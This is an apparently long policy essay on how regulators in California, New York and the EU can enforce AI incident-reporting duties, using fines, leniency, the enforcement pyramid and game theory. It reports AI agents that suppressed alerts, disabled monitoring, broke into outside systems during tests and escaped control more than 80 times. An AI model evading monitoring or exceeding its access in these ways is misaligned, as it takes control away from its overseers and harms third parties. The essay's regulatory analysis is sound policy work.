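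The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists New York's higher rate for repeated violations among the main differences between the acts. Such a rate makes sense because a company that has paid $1 million and then hides another incident has shown that $1 million was too little. An authority will usually watch that company more closely, so both the chance of a penalty and its size go up. New York's act does not state whether a violation counts as "subsequent" only after a court has ruled on an earlier one. If no earlier ruling is needed, the penalties for the 12 missing tiers could reach $34 million in New York, with $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the others.

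Daily penalties work well for documents that the authority knows to expect. DIGIT can see when a developer it knows about has not registered, and the company can stop the penalty at any time by filing. A single fine doesn't give a late company the same reason to file soon, because the company may owe no more after a year than after a week.

A daily penalty can discourage a developer from reporting an incident it has hidden. Suppose a developer has concealed an incident for 100 days at $1 million a day. Reporting it now would cost $120 million, made up of $100 million in accumulated penalties and $20 million for the reporting itself. If the developer stays silent and the authority finds out a year later, it would owe 465 days of penalties plus the same $20 million, or $485 million. If the chance of that is one in five, the expected cost of silence is $97 million, which is less than the cost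 of reporting. The longer the developer has waited, the more it would owe if it came forward. If the authority forgave the accumulated penalty for companies that report before anyone finds out, reporting would cost only $20 million, far less than staying silent. The EU has more flexibility because the Commission considers the nature and gravity of a breach as well as its duration when it sets a fine.

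### Leniency and confidentiality for companies that report

An authority can also make reporting more attractive by lowering its cost, r. With a maximum fine of $1 million and a 20% chance of proving concealment, a developer will report only if reporting costs no more than $250,000. A single outside investigation could cost more than that. If the maximum fine is $1.5 billion and the chance of proof is the same, the limit is $375 million.

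Punishing the incident itself raises the fine needed to deter concealment. A company that expects a lawsuit over whatever it reports must add the likely damages to r, its cost of reporting. A company that conceals the incident faces the same lawsuit only if the authority discovers it, which happens with probability p. At a 20% chance of discovery, each extra dollar of expected liability therefore adds four dollars to the fine needed. If a report exposed the company to another $100 million in liability, the fine would have to rise from $80 million to $480 million.

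California's lawsuit against OpenAI may have added to r in this way. The state wants the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct it calls risky. The Hugging Face attack would have been hard to conceal, since the victim had described it publicly before OpenAI did. But the Associated Press reported that the Attorney General also cited OpenAI's own disclosure in October that its internal agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Outsiders would have had trouble discovering that, and another company's lawyers might now advise against publishing something similar. OpenAI said it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with such behaviour and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had found. The state, however, also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and hiding the full extent of its violations. If it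 wins on those points, other companies will have more to fear from concealing problems as well as from disclosing them.

Forgiving every incident that a company reports would give developers less reason to prevent incidents. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, people decide whether to cause harm by comparing their gain with the smaller of the expected penalties for reporting and for staying silent. They propose charging those who report exactly the expected sanction for silence. Someone with a 20% chance of a $100 million sanction would pay $20 million if they reported. People then have the same incentive to avoid harm as they would without self-reporting, but the authority no longer has to look for those who have reported, and those who report no longer risk a much larger loss.

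The discount should depend on how much the authority already knows. Kaplow and Shavell recommend a large discount for someone who confesses when the police have little evidence, and a small one when they have almost solved the case. An AI developer that reports a model's deception before anyone outside has heard of it would get most of the discount, while one that comes forward after the victim has published its account would get little. A confession is especially useful when the authority knows about an attack but not who was behind it, as with the hijacked German website, because it ends the search.

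Other laws already make failure to report a separate offence. Kaplow and Shavell cite an American environmental law under which failing to report a release of hazardous substances can bring a fine or prison, apart from any penalty for the release. Federal sentencing guidelines also treat organisations more harshly if they did not report their offences. But Kaplow and Shavell found that penalty reductions for reporting were often too small in practice, even where offenders had a good chance of escaping detection.

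California did not build leniency for developers into its regime. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose expert recommendations SB 53 was meant to carry out, discusses safe harbours, which legally protect people who act in a specified way. Its final version clarifies that these are for outside researchers, not AI companies. In the EU, the Commission must take a company's commitments under the code of practice into account when it sets a fine, which rewards signing the code more than reporting a particular incident.

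The states instead offer confidentiality by exempting the reports from public-records requests. In New York, the exemption still applies when DIGIT passes a report to another public body. The states' annual summaries must combine the incidents and leave out names, but with so few developers, readers may guess which company a summary describes. Confidentiality lowers the part of r that comes from customers and competitors. It reduces legal costs much less, because the Attorney General can still learn of the report and begin an investigation. A state that wanted more reports could promise not to seek penalties over facts it learned only from a prompt and complete report, while remaining free to act on evidence from elsewhere.

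### The case for low caps

In Kaplow and Shavell's basic model, the best fine for concealment is the highest possible one, which they suggest could equal everything the offender owns. This assumes that the authority makes no mistakes. The case for high fines is much weaker if the authority sometimes punishes the innocent, because in a system that otherwise works perfectly, every guilty party reports and only innocent people pay the fine for silence. Kaplow and Shavell accept that lower sanctions may then be better if people dislike risk.

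Such mistakes are easy to make with AI incidents. A company may decide in good faith that a model's deception did not materially increase catastrophic risk, and a court may disagree two years later. If that disagreement could cost $1.5 billion, a cautious company would report anything that looked remotely similar, and the authority would have to sort through it all. A low maximum penalty limits both the injustice of punishing good-faith mistakes and the number of defensive reports.

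High fines may also slow the adoption of AI. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that sells access to its AI and the businesses that build on it. In the model, audits backed by fines increase spending on safety without extra government subsidies, but they reduce the profits from using AI. Because the model assumes perfect enforcement, it gives little guidance on how high a fine should be when most breaches might go unnoticed.

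The trade group Chamber of Progress, which opposed SB 53, complained that the law would make developers spend time and money on "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). That complaint applies better to fines over frameworks and risk assessments than to fines for failing to report incidents.

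Legislators also had a political reason to keep the penalty low. Newsom had vetoed a broader AI safety bill in 2024, which Meta and OpenAI had opposed, and said that SB 53 struck the right balance by working with the companies without "submitting to industry". He might also have vetoed a bill with a $10 million maximum. A law with small fines still requires companies to report, and some will do so because it is the law.

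The worry about mistakes justifies smaller fines for honest errors, but not necessarily a low maximum for deliberate concealment. The EU sets a high maximum, but the Commission must give the company a hearing before it decides, and the fine must be proportionate. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. California could restore the $10 million maximum for companies that knowingly hide an incident and keep the $1 million maximum for other companies. If reporting cost a company $20 million, though, the state would still have to find and prove two-thirds of hidden incidents to deter concealment, unless it also made reporting cheaper.

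## Ordering the tools: the enforcement pyramid

A fine is often not the best tool for an authority to start with. If a developer misses a deadline because a new employee didn't know about it, a phone call may be enough. If a developer hides a dangerous incident and then refuses to hand over its logs, a fine may achieve little. The authority has to decide which tool to use first and when to move to a harsher one.

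Responsive regulation is the theory that an authority should start with persuasion, then escalate or relax according to how the regulated party behaves. Its best-known form comes from Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which drew partly on interviews and observation in nursing homes, coal mines and pharmaceutical companies.

### From persuasion to exclusion

Ayres and Braithwaite arrange an authority's tools in an enforcement pyramid, with mild and frequent ones at the base and severe and rare ones at the top. Their example has six levels. For a nursing home that ties residents to their chairs to save on staff, they might work like this:

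1. **Persuasion.** An inspector explains the harm and asks the manager to stop.
2. **Warning letter.** The authority states in writing what the home must change and what will happen if it doesn't.
3. **Civil penalty.** The home pays a fine but gets no criminal record.
4. **Criminal penalty.** Prosecutors take the home or its managers to court.
5. **Licence suspension.** The home may not operate until it complies.
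6. **Licence revocation.** The home closes for good.

The width of each level shows its share of all enforcement, so most cases should end with persuasion. The levels can differ between industries, and Ayres and Braithwaite say this set would not suit banking. Whatever the levels, the authority should always have a next step, and the company should know it.

They also propose a second pyramid, for an industry as a whole. At its base, companies regulate themselves. One level up is "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules, the authority approves them, and the state steps in if the company does not enforce them. The third level is ordinary government rules with punishment at the authority's discretion, and the top level is government rules with automatic punishment.

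Regulation of frontier AI has already moved up this second pyramid. SB 53 made large developers' voluntary safety frameworks binding, which comes close to enforced self-regulation, except that no state official has to approve the frameworks. An official reviewing OpenAI's framework for approval could have asked the company to clarify the wording it later called ambiguous in its dispute with the Midas Project.

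### Starting low, escalating and returning

Persuasion is cheap. Ayres and Braithwaite remark that a mining inspectorate that relies on punishment will spend more time in court than in mines.

A friendly inspector also learns more. In the fieldwork, safety directors at coal mines would take the inspector aside and say that head office had refused to pay for a repair, but would pay if the inspector insisted. Staff told little to inspectors who arrived looking for someone to punish. This is a strong reason for an AI authority to start gently, because the developer and its employees hold most of the evidence about an incident.

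Punishment can also weaken a company's own wish to comply. Some nursing home managers cared about their residents and resented inspectors who assumed the worst of them. Ayres and Braithwaite connect this with more than 50 psychological studies in which people lost interest in a task after someone tried to control them with rewards, deadlines or surveillance. Much of the research they cite was done on children and students, so it is only a rough guide to how a large company behaves.

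When an authority relies on punishment, companies may also look for loopholes, and officials may write ever more detailed rules to close them. Closing loopholes this way is especially hard when the technology changes faster than the rules, as it does in AI.

But some companies will take advantage of an authority that only persuades. Chester Bowles, who worked on US price controls during the Second World War, estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey as long as the threat to punish the 5% was credible. Escalation also discourages stalling. A company that can always negotiate saves money by putting off compliance, even if it expects to give in eventually. It gains much less from waiting if each refusal leads to a higher penalty and more frequent inspections.

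Once the company cooperates, the authority should return to milder treatment, since a company that expects harsh treatment whatever it does has no reason to change. Ayres and Braithwaite adopt a maxim from politics, "Forgive but never forget," meaning that an official can stop punishing a company and still remember how far to trust its assurances.

The levels also suit different causes of non-compliance. An incompetent company may need advice, while one that weighs costs against benefits may respond to a fine. If a company responds to neither, the authority can still stop it from operating.

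### The repeated game

*Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) uses game theory to explain why a company that cares only about money might cooperate with a regulator. Its main example draws on two pollution cases in California. In one, a company worked with the local agency and changed its production methods, which reduced emissions more cheaply than the equipment the law required. In the other, the company fought the agency in court for years, then installed the smallest legal device and ran it as inefficiently as it could.

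The table gives his illustrative figures, with the company's yearly cost and the yearly cut in pollution.

| | Authority is flexible | Authority enforces every rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Company complies** | $2 million; 100 tons | $4 million; 125 tons |
| **Company evades** | $1 million; 50 tons | $3 million; 75 tons |

The company saves $1 million by evading, whether or not the authority is strict, and the authority prevents another 25 tons of pollution by being strict, whether or not the company evades. If they deal with each other only once, the company will therefore evade and the authority will be strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because the company pays $3 million for a cut of 75 tons, although both would have done better with cooperation, at $2 million and 100 tons.

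Repeated dealings can change the outcome if the authority plays "tit for tat". The authority starts out flexible, is strict in the year after the company evades, and becomes flexible again once the company complies. A company that evades for one year saves $1 million. If it then complies, it pays $4 million the next year instead of $2 million. Because the extra $2 million comes a year later, the company gives it less weight. Scholz assumes that a typical company of the time valued $1 next year at about 80 cents today. The later loss is worth $1.6 million today, more than the $1 million gain, so the company is worse off if it evades. Evasion would be worthwhile only if the company valued $1 next year at less than 50 cents today.

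In this basic model, the authority always learns what the company did. A concealed AI incident may never come to light, so the calculation also needs the chance of discovery. Let G be the one-time gain from concealment and L the loss from the tougher treatment that follows. Let d be today's value of a dollar next year, and p, as before, the chance that the authority finds and proves the concealment. Reporting is stable if:

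G ≤ p × d × L

In the pollution example, G is $1 million, L is $2 million and d is 0.8, so the authority must catch at least 62.5% of evasions.

The developer from the earlier examples faces a reporting cost of $20 million, a 20% chance of proof and a maximum fine of $1 million.

- Concealment costs the developer 20% of $21 million on average, or $4.2 million.
- The gain from concealment, G, is therefore $15.8 million.
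- With d at 0.8, the tougher treatment must cost the developer at least $15.8 million ÷ (0.2 × 0.8), or about $99 million.
- If the tougher treatment lasted three years, it would have to cost about $40 million a year.

If the authority could find and prove half of all hidden incidents, the total would fall from $99 million to about $24 million.

A low maximum fine therefore matters less if the law lets the authority make a company's later dealings with it more expensive, for example by ordering audits or delaying the release of a new model. The authority can also increase L, the difference between good and bad treatment, by treating reliable companies better. New York, for instance, can let a developer file its risk summaries less often than every three months, and could withdraw that permission from a company that hid an incident. But saving some paperwork is worth far less than $15.8 million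 to any developer, so this privilege could only be a small part of L.

### The benign big gun

Ayres and Braithwaite expect mild tools to work better when the authority also has a very severe one. They call such an authority a "benign big gun". A company that can see that repeated refusals lead to the severe penalty has reason to settle early, so the authority seldom needs to use it.

They think the power to punish severely works best when nobody mentions it. They describe a taxpayer who briefly thinks of cheating, remembers the tax office and drops the idea, preferring to think of himself as honest. If an auditor later treats an innocent mistake on his return as fraud, he stops thinking about what he owes and concentrates on beating the auditor.

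The term comes from *Of Manners Gentle*, for which Grabosky and Braithwaite (1986) interviewed senior officials at 96 Australian agencies and grouped the agencies by how they enforced the law. One group of 17 agencies had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. The Reserve Bank could take over other banks, the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal could take away television licences, and two state regulators could shut down oil rigs. A lawyer for a consumer group called the tribunal's approach "regulation by raised eyebrows".

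Grabosky and Braithwaite did not measure whether companies obeyed these agencies, and they left open whether an agency's informal disapproval could change what a company did. An agency may leave a severe power unused because every company obeys, or because its officials would never dare to use it. Their findings allow either explanation. Australian agencies in general were gentle, especially with big companies, and a third had not prosecuted anyone in three years. Some officials were embarrassed that their strongest powers existed.

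Later evidence suggests that the severity of a sanction matters less than the probability of enforcement. *Deterrence and the Impact of Calculative Thinking on Business Compliance* (2011) found this in a survey of Australian businesses, and Becker had noticed much the same about American felonies. If California gained the power to ban a model but no better way of finding hidden incidents, developers might not behave very differently.

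Frequent small fines with no severe penalty behind them may be worse than either. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, whose "flea-bite" fines annoyed companies and ended their cooperation but were too small to deter them. A $1 million fine could have the same effect on a developer with billions of dollars in revenue.

### When the available sanctions are too weak or too harsh

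An enforcement pyramid is of little use without sanctions of intermediate severity. Some agencies can do nothing between sending a letter and closing a business. A broadcasting regulator whose only real power is to take a television station off the air can't use it for a minor breach, because neither the public nor politicians would accept that. The station knows this and can ignore the threat. Similarly, when the penalty for a crime seems excessive, juries refuse to convict and police officers avoid making arrests.

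Fines can also be too small to deter or so large that they harm the wrong people. A fine large enough to deter a company may be more than it can pay, a problem the legal scholar John Coffee called the "deterrence trap". In that case, the company's employees and creditors suffer for what its managers did. The largest AI developers could pay very large fines, but a ban on their models would hurt the many businesses that use them.

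Ayres and Braithwaite reply that the authority needs more steps in between, so it can respond proportionately to each refusal. One such step makes the company help with its own punishment. The US Securities and Exchange Commission persuaded firms such as Gulf Oil to pay for independent lawyers, who reported publicly on the firm's misconduct and on which senior managers should lose their jobs. This cost the commission little, and the firms had reason to agree, since refusing could have led to something worse.

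An AI authority could use the same method after an incident. The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in left out OpenAI's response, at OpenAI's request. An authority could insist on an inquiry without such limits if it could impose a heavier sanction on a company that refused. California's legislators would probably have to create that sanction first, because SB 53's maximum fine is too low.

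### The compliance trap

Even a complete set of sanctions may fail if companies don't accept that breaking the rule is wrong. In *The “Compliance” Trap*, Parker (2006) studied how the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) dealt with cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree on prices or divide up customers. The commission had explicitly adopted the enforcement pyramid. Parker examined four of its most successful cases and interviewed its staff, business people and lawyers.

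The fines were too low to deter anyone by themselves. The cartels' estimated profits were more than twice the penalties in a case about electrical transformers, and more than 50 times the penalties in one about fire protection equipment. The commission made up for this with long investigations and bad publicity. The freight company TNT settled in one afternoon of talks, which began at A$23 million and ended at A$6 million. Someone familiar with the company's decision told Parker that the litigation had produced at least one newspaper story a week and had distracted management, at a cost far above the legal fees. TNT admitted the misconduct to settle, then publicly denied any guilt and said it had withdrawn its defence "purely for commercial reasons".

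The commission was trying to make cartels expensive and to convince companies that they were wrong. Parker argues that moral criticism backfires if politicians do not treat the offence as serious. Companies then regard the criticism as unfair, become less committed to obeying the law, and lobby the government to weaken the authority. The authority can avoid this reaction by enforcing the law softly, but then it changes nothing. Parker calls this dilemma the compliance trap and concludes that only political support can get an authority out of it.

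Such support can grow. Anticompetitive agreements were common in Australian trade associations in the 1960s. By the early 2000s, business people described a generational change in attitudes, and the government had accepted a proposal to make cartels a crime.

Ayres and Braithwaite propose a partial answer, which they call tripartism. Public interest groups would take part in dealings between the authority and the companies, giving the authority an ally when companies put pressure on it. In California, the Midas Project already does some of this from outside, using public documents.

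The AI industry has already shown its political influence over the laws in California and New York, so the compliance trap is a real danger for the authorities there. The danger may be greater for some duties than for others, because a company can dismiss a fine over a missing risk tier as a dispute about paperwork, but few people would defend a company for hiding the theft of a dangerous model. OpenAI itself asked for stronger monitoring rules after the Hugging Face break-in, which makes it harder for the industry to call such rules illegitimate.

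### Mixed motives and rare contact

Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, question how much the pyramid helps when companies have mixed motives and the authority seldom deals with them. A company may break a rule because of competition or its internal culture, and pay little attention to what the authority does next. The authority may also be unable to respond as the theory requires. Baldwin and Black describe a government department whose inflexible use of staff and resources made it hard to adjust inspections.

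Ayres and Braithwaite reply that mixed motives are a reason to use the pyramid. The same manager can be caring one month and greedy the next, and an inspector can't reliably tell in advance which. Starting with persuasion encourages the manager's better side, and the inspector can move to the later steps if that fails. This answer works well for a single nursing home manager, but less well for a developer whose safety staff want to report an incident while its executives are worried about a rival's next release. The authority would need to know who in the company makes the decision.

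They concede more when contact is rare, because persuasion gives a company no financial reason to comply if it will never meet the authority again. Scholz adds that a company cares less about future treatment if the authority is slow to learn what the company did. OSHA had one inspector for every 1,515 sites, while a California dairy inspectorate with a reputation for cooperation had one for every 63.

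Parker and Nielsen (2011) tested responsive regulation on businesses' experience of the ACCC and found some support for the theory, but only a minority of the businesses saw the commission as a responsive regulator. An authority can thus adopt the pyramid as its official policy without most companies noticing. This is a serious practical limit, because the theory depends on companies expecting their behaviour to change how the authority treats them.

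### A handful of rich developers

Frontier AI meets some of the theory's conditions unusually well. The field has so few developers that an authority could assign several officials to each one. The quarterly risk summaries and the documents for each new model also give both sides regular chances to cooperate or refuse.

But those routine contacts reveal little about hidden incidents. Scholz notes that when inspectors can't tell whether a company is complying, they judge it partly by its managers' attitude and competence. So a developer with a pleasant, efficient compliance team could earn lenient treatment while its engineers kept quiet about a model that had deceived them.

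In California, the Office of Emergency Services could build a working relationship with developers, but has to leave penalties to the Attorney General. If the two offices do not coordinate, the state may sue a company that has just begun to cooperate, or fail to sue one that has repeatedly refused. The European Commission can avoid this more easily because its AI Office both works with developers and handles penalties.

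Competition may make developers care less about the future. Suppose a company believes the next few months will decide which developer leads the industry, so it values a dollar next year at only 40 cents. In the earlier example, the tougher treatment would then have to cost the company about $198 million instead of $99 million. A company close to bankruptcy would care even less about how the authority treated it next year.

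The small number of companies also makes it easier for them to resist together. Scholz shows that an authority may be tempted to demand more and more from companies that cooperate, until all of them would be better off refusing. Among thousands of firms, each has a reason to comply even if the others refuse. A few developers with the same trade groups and similar lawyers might hold out longer if an authority regularly used voluntary disclosures as grounds for lawsuits.

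### Sudden and irreversible harm

Tit for tat lets every company evade once before the authority becomes strict. Scholz counts it as an advantage that the authority loses out only once to a company that always evades, which in his pollution example means 50 tons of emissions. But if a developer conceals that it has lost control of a dangerous model, the first evasion could be followed by a catastrophe that no later penalty would undo.

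Gradual escalation is also slow. An authority that spent a month at each of the six levels would take five months to reach the top, whereas the attack on Hugging Face unfolded within hours.

The authority can deal with this by basing its first step on the danger and its later steps on how the developer behaves. A late quarterly summary calls for a reminder. If there is good evidence that a developer has hidden the theft of a dangerous model's weights, or that a model is still evading the developer's control, the authority should be able to order the developer at once to preserve its records and, if necessary, to stop using the model. Such an order need not be a punishment, and it could expire as soon as the developer showed that the danger was over, which would limit the damage if the authority was wrong.

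Starting higher on the pyramid helps only once the authority has learned of the danger. Until then, whether the company reports depends on what it expects the authority to do if it finds out.

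## The steps authorities can take against AI developers, and those taken so far

By early December 2026, no authority had announced a fine against an AI developer for breaking a safety-reporting duty. California had gone furthest by suing OpenAI under older laws that apply to any business. The European Commission had sent formal questions to more than 30 companies and planned to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. New York was still setting up its office, because its act does not take effect until January 2027.

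### The EU's steps from dialogue to fine

The AI Act gives the European Commission its powers over providers of general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules for using those powers. It dates from 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the power to fine began.

| Step | What happens | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal dialogue | The AI Office and the company discuss compliance | Since August 2025 |
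| Request for information (Article 91) | The company must supply documents or answers by a deadline | Since August 2026 |
| Model evaluation (Article 92) | The Commission, or experts it appoints, test the model | None announced |
| Measures or commitments (Article 93) | The Commission requires changes, or makes the company's own promises binding | None announced |
| Opening of proceedings | The Commission formally considers a fine | Planned for December or January |
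| Preliminary findings | The Commission sets out the suspected breach, and the company has at least 21 days to answer | None announced |
| Fine (Article 101) | The Commission decides whether to fine the company and how much | None |
| Court review | The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine | None |

The Commission does not have to follow this order exactly. It can ask questions, test a model or require changes before it opens proceedings. It can also order interim measures at that stage, including keeping a model off the market, but only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the evidence appears at first sight to show a breach.

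Gradual escalation is too slow for a dangerous model, and interim measures partly solve this. But a market ban has no effect on a model that the company uses only internally, like the main model in the Hugging Face break-in. The regulation mentions a market ban only as an example of an interim measure, so the Commission could try to order a company to stop a test. The company would probably reply that the Act does not cover models in testing.

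To evaluate a model, the Commission may demand its weights, its source code and access to the computers it runs on, up to the level of access the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider their ties to AI providers, including contracts from at least the previous 12 months. This may make experts harder to choose, because some of the groups with the most experience of testing frontier models have worked with the developers.

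Testing a model shows what it can do, but a case about a late or missing report depends on what the company's staff knew and when. According to a law firm's guide on Mondaq, the AI Office can interview people and inspect premises when it investigates certain AI systems, such as products a company builds on its own model. The guide lists no such powers for the models themselves. Inspectors could therefore visit a company about its chatbot, but would depend mainly on written answers to find out whether it had concealed an incident with an unreleased model.

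Once the Commission issues preliminary findings, the company can see the documents they cite, with other people's confidential information removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file unredacted, except for the authorities' internal papers, if they agree to keep it secret. These rights make a fine easier to defend in court, but they could worry an employee who has passed documents to the AI Office. Anyone who supplies documents voluntarily is treated as agreeing that the Commission may show them to the company's side under these rules. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document if disclosure would harm the person who supplied it more than it would help the defence.

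The Commission can also close a case without a fine and reopen it if the company breaks a binding commitment, if the company's information turns out to have been incomplete or misleading, or if the model's risks change significantly. A company that settles therefore still has a reason to keep its promises, which fits Ayres and Braithwaite's advice to forgive a company but remember what it did.

### A year of duties without fines

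The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have longer to comply, and WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises companies to check which of their models qualify for the extra time.

The intervening year gave companies time to prepare. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU, calls the AI Office's approach during that year very cooperative. Mätzler thinks the office now expects companies to have worked out whether the Act covers their models, prepared their documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the code of practice or found another way to comply.

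But The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* concluded that European regulators depended on companies volunteering access. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had also met with Anthropic four or five times about Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, but they had not yet discussed access. Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected partners for security reasons, so its caution was not necessarily resistance. Even so, the Commission had no penalty it could use to press for an answer.

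The delay also complicates the first cases. OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems in May 2026, entered the Australian Medicare portal in June and attacked Hugging Face in July, all before the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August. A company could argue that the Commission may not fine it for anything it did before that date. The Commission could answer that a missing report is a continuing breach, because the company still owes the report. That argument is weaker for a risk assessment due before a test in July, since the test is over.

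### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mondaq's guide gives the date as 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August, so the guide must be wrong. The recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

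According to Mondaq, one of the two sets of questions went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. These companies had not published the required summary of the material used to train their models. They had also not taken part in the AI Office's informal talks, so the office could not use those talks to persuade them to comply.

The other set of requests concerned safety and security. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, though its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The AI Office asked how the companies protected their models and how they monitored use after release. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the office also asked what access outside evaluators had received and what the companies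 had done about the evaluators' safety recommendations.

Those last questions are well chosen because the AI Office can check the company's answers against an outside evaluator's own copy of its recommendations. Whether a company has had any incidents is harder to check.

The AI Office titled the letters "Simple request for information", which could mislead a company about whether it can ignore them. When the office investigates an AI system, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it replies inaccurately. But a provider of a general-purpose model can be fined for not answering at all. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the possible fines. The threatened fines are only for failing to answer properly, so a company can avoid them by replying fully and truthfully, even if its reply reveals a different breach.

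### From general questions to two suspects

In October the Commission began asking about particular incidents. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that the Commission named OpenAI and Anthropic as the recipients of its requests, whereas it had previously given only the number of companies. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Virkkunen had called a meeting of the Act's scientific panel on 9 October and that the AI Office followed the panel's advice in its requests.

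Anthropic's incidents happened during cybersecurity tests with an outside partner, Irregular. A configuration mistake connected the model to the real internet instead of a simulation, and the model broke into the systems of three organisations, mostly by exploiting weak passwords and poorly protected services. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents each company had had, whether any had affected European organisations and how the company had since changed its risk assessments. It had sent each company two requests and received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

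Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December, citing people familiar with the plans, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or in January at the latest. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

The case may be about risk assessment rather than reporting. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. OpenAI had notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack, although the Commission could still find fault with the notification's timing or content. If the Commission fined OpenAI for poor risk assessment, other developers would learn little about how it treats a company that doesn't report an incident.

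The Commission also has to show that the Act applies. One of its officials told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. The official cited Hugging Face as an example. On this reading, two companies could run the same careless test, and only the one whose model escaped would have broken the law. A developer that waited to see what happened would also have missed its chance to assess the risk beforehand. Lawyers for OpenAI and Anthropic are likely to challenge this interpretation, and the EU's courts may have to rule on it before the Commission can collect a fine.

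### California's case from disclosure to lawsuit

California took 118 days to get from OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face attack, on 21 July, to a lawsuit.

Other states acted first. In August the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to OpenAI, demanding an explanation. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird, who led the group, said the company had "badly managed a security test". The states told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026). Such a letter takes little effort to send, needs no new law, and is useful early on, before the company overwrites its logs.

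Within weeks, Alabama escalated to a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence. The state issued it on 20 August under its law against deceptive trade practices, with a deadline of 14 September, and announced it four days later in the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The subpoena contained 16 requests. According to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, the state used the eighth to ask OpenAI to identify every employee who had ever raised a safety concern about any model test.

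Such a list would show investigators whom to interview. It could also frighten the people the state most needs to hear from. An engineer who told a manager about a problem in confidence might not do so again after their name went to a prosecutor. Alabama could have asked for the concerns first, and then for names only where a concern seemed important.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack in early September. He said his office had been involved with the incident from the start, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. In 2025, Bonta had approved OpenAI's corporate restructuring in return for a binding agreement that included security commitments, such as an internal committee to review the safety of each model.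 He said at a conference in September that he was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

California then served its own subpoena. Some reports date it to September and others to October, but Attorney General Bonta served it at the end of September, and most of the press learned of it on 1 October. The California Department of Justice wrote in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that he had served it "yesterday". It posted that press release late on 30 September and updated it the next morning.

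During the investigation, OpenAI told Bonta's office that by its own count it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, more than it had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Not all of these incidents were cyberattacks. The state later made the figure a central allegation, so other companies may be more reluctant to volunteer such numbers.

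The state says it did not get the details it wanted from OpenAI about each incident. In the complaint, it describes the company's response as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the office several times.

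Bonta sued on 16 November, about seven weeks after serving the subpoena. He could instead have taken the smaller step of asking a court to enforce the subpoena. A lawsuit lets the state demand evidence through discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that this could produce a fuller account of what had happened. If OpenAI settles before trial, much of that account may never become public.

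### Suing without the AI act

California's complaint makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says the company misled the public about how safely it develops and tests its models and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it harms or endangers a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the possible harm outweighs any social value of unsafe testing.

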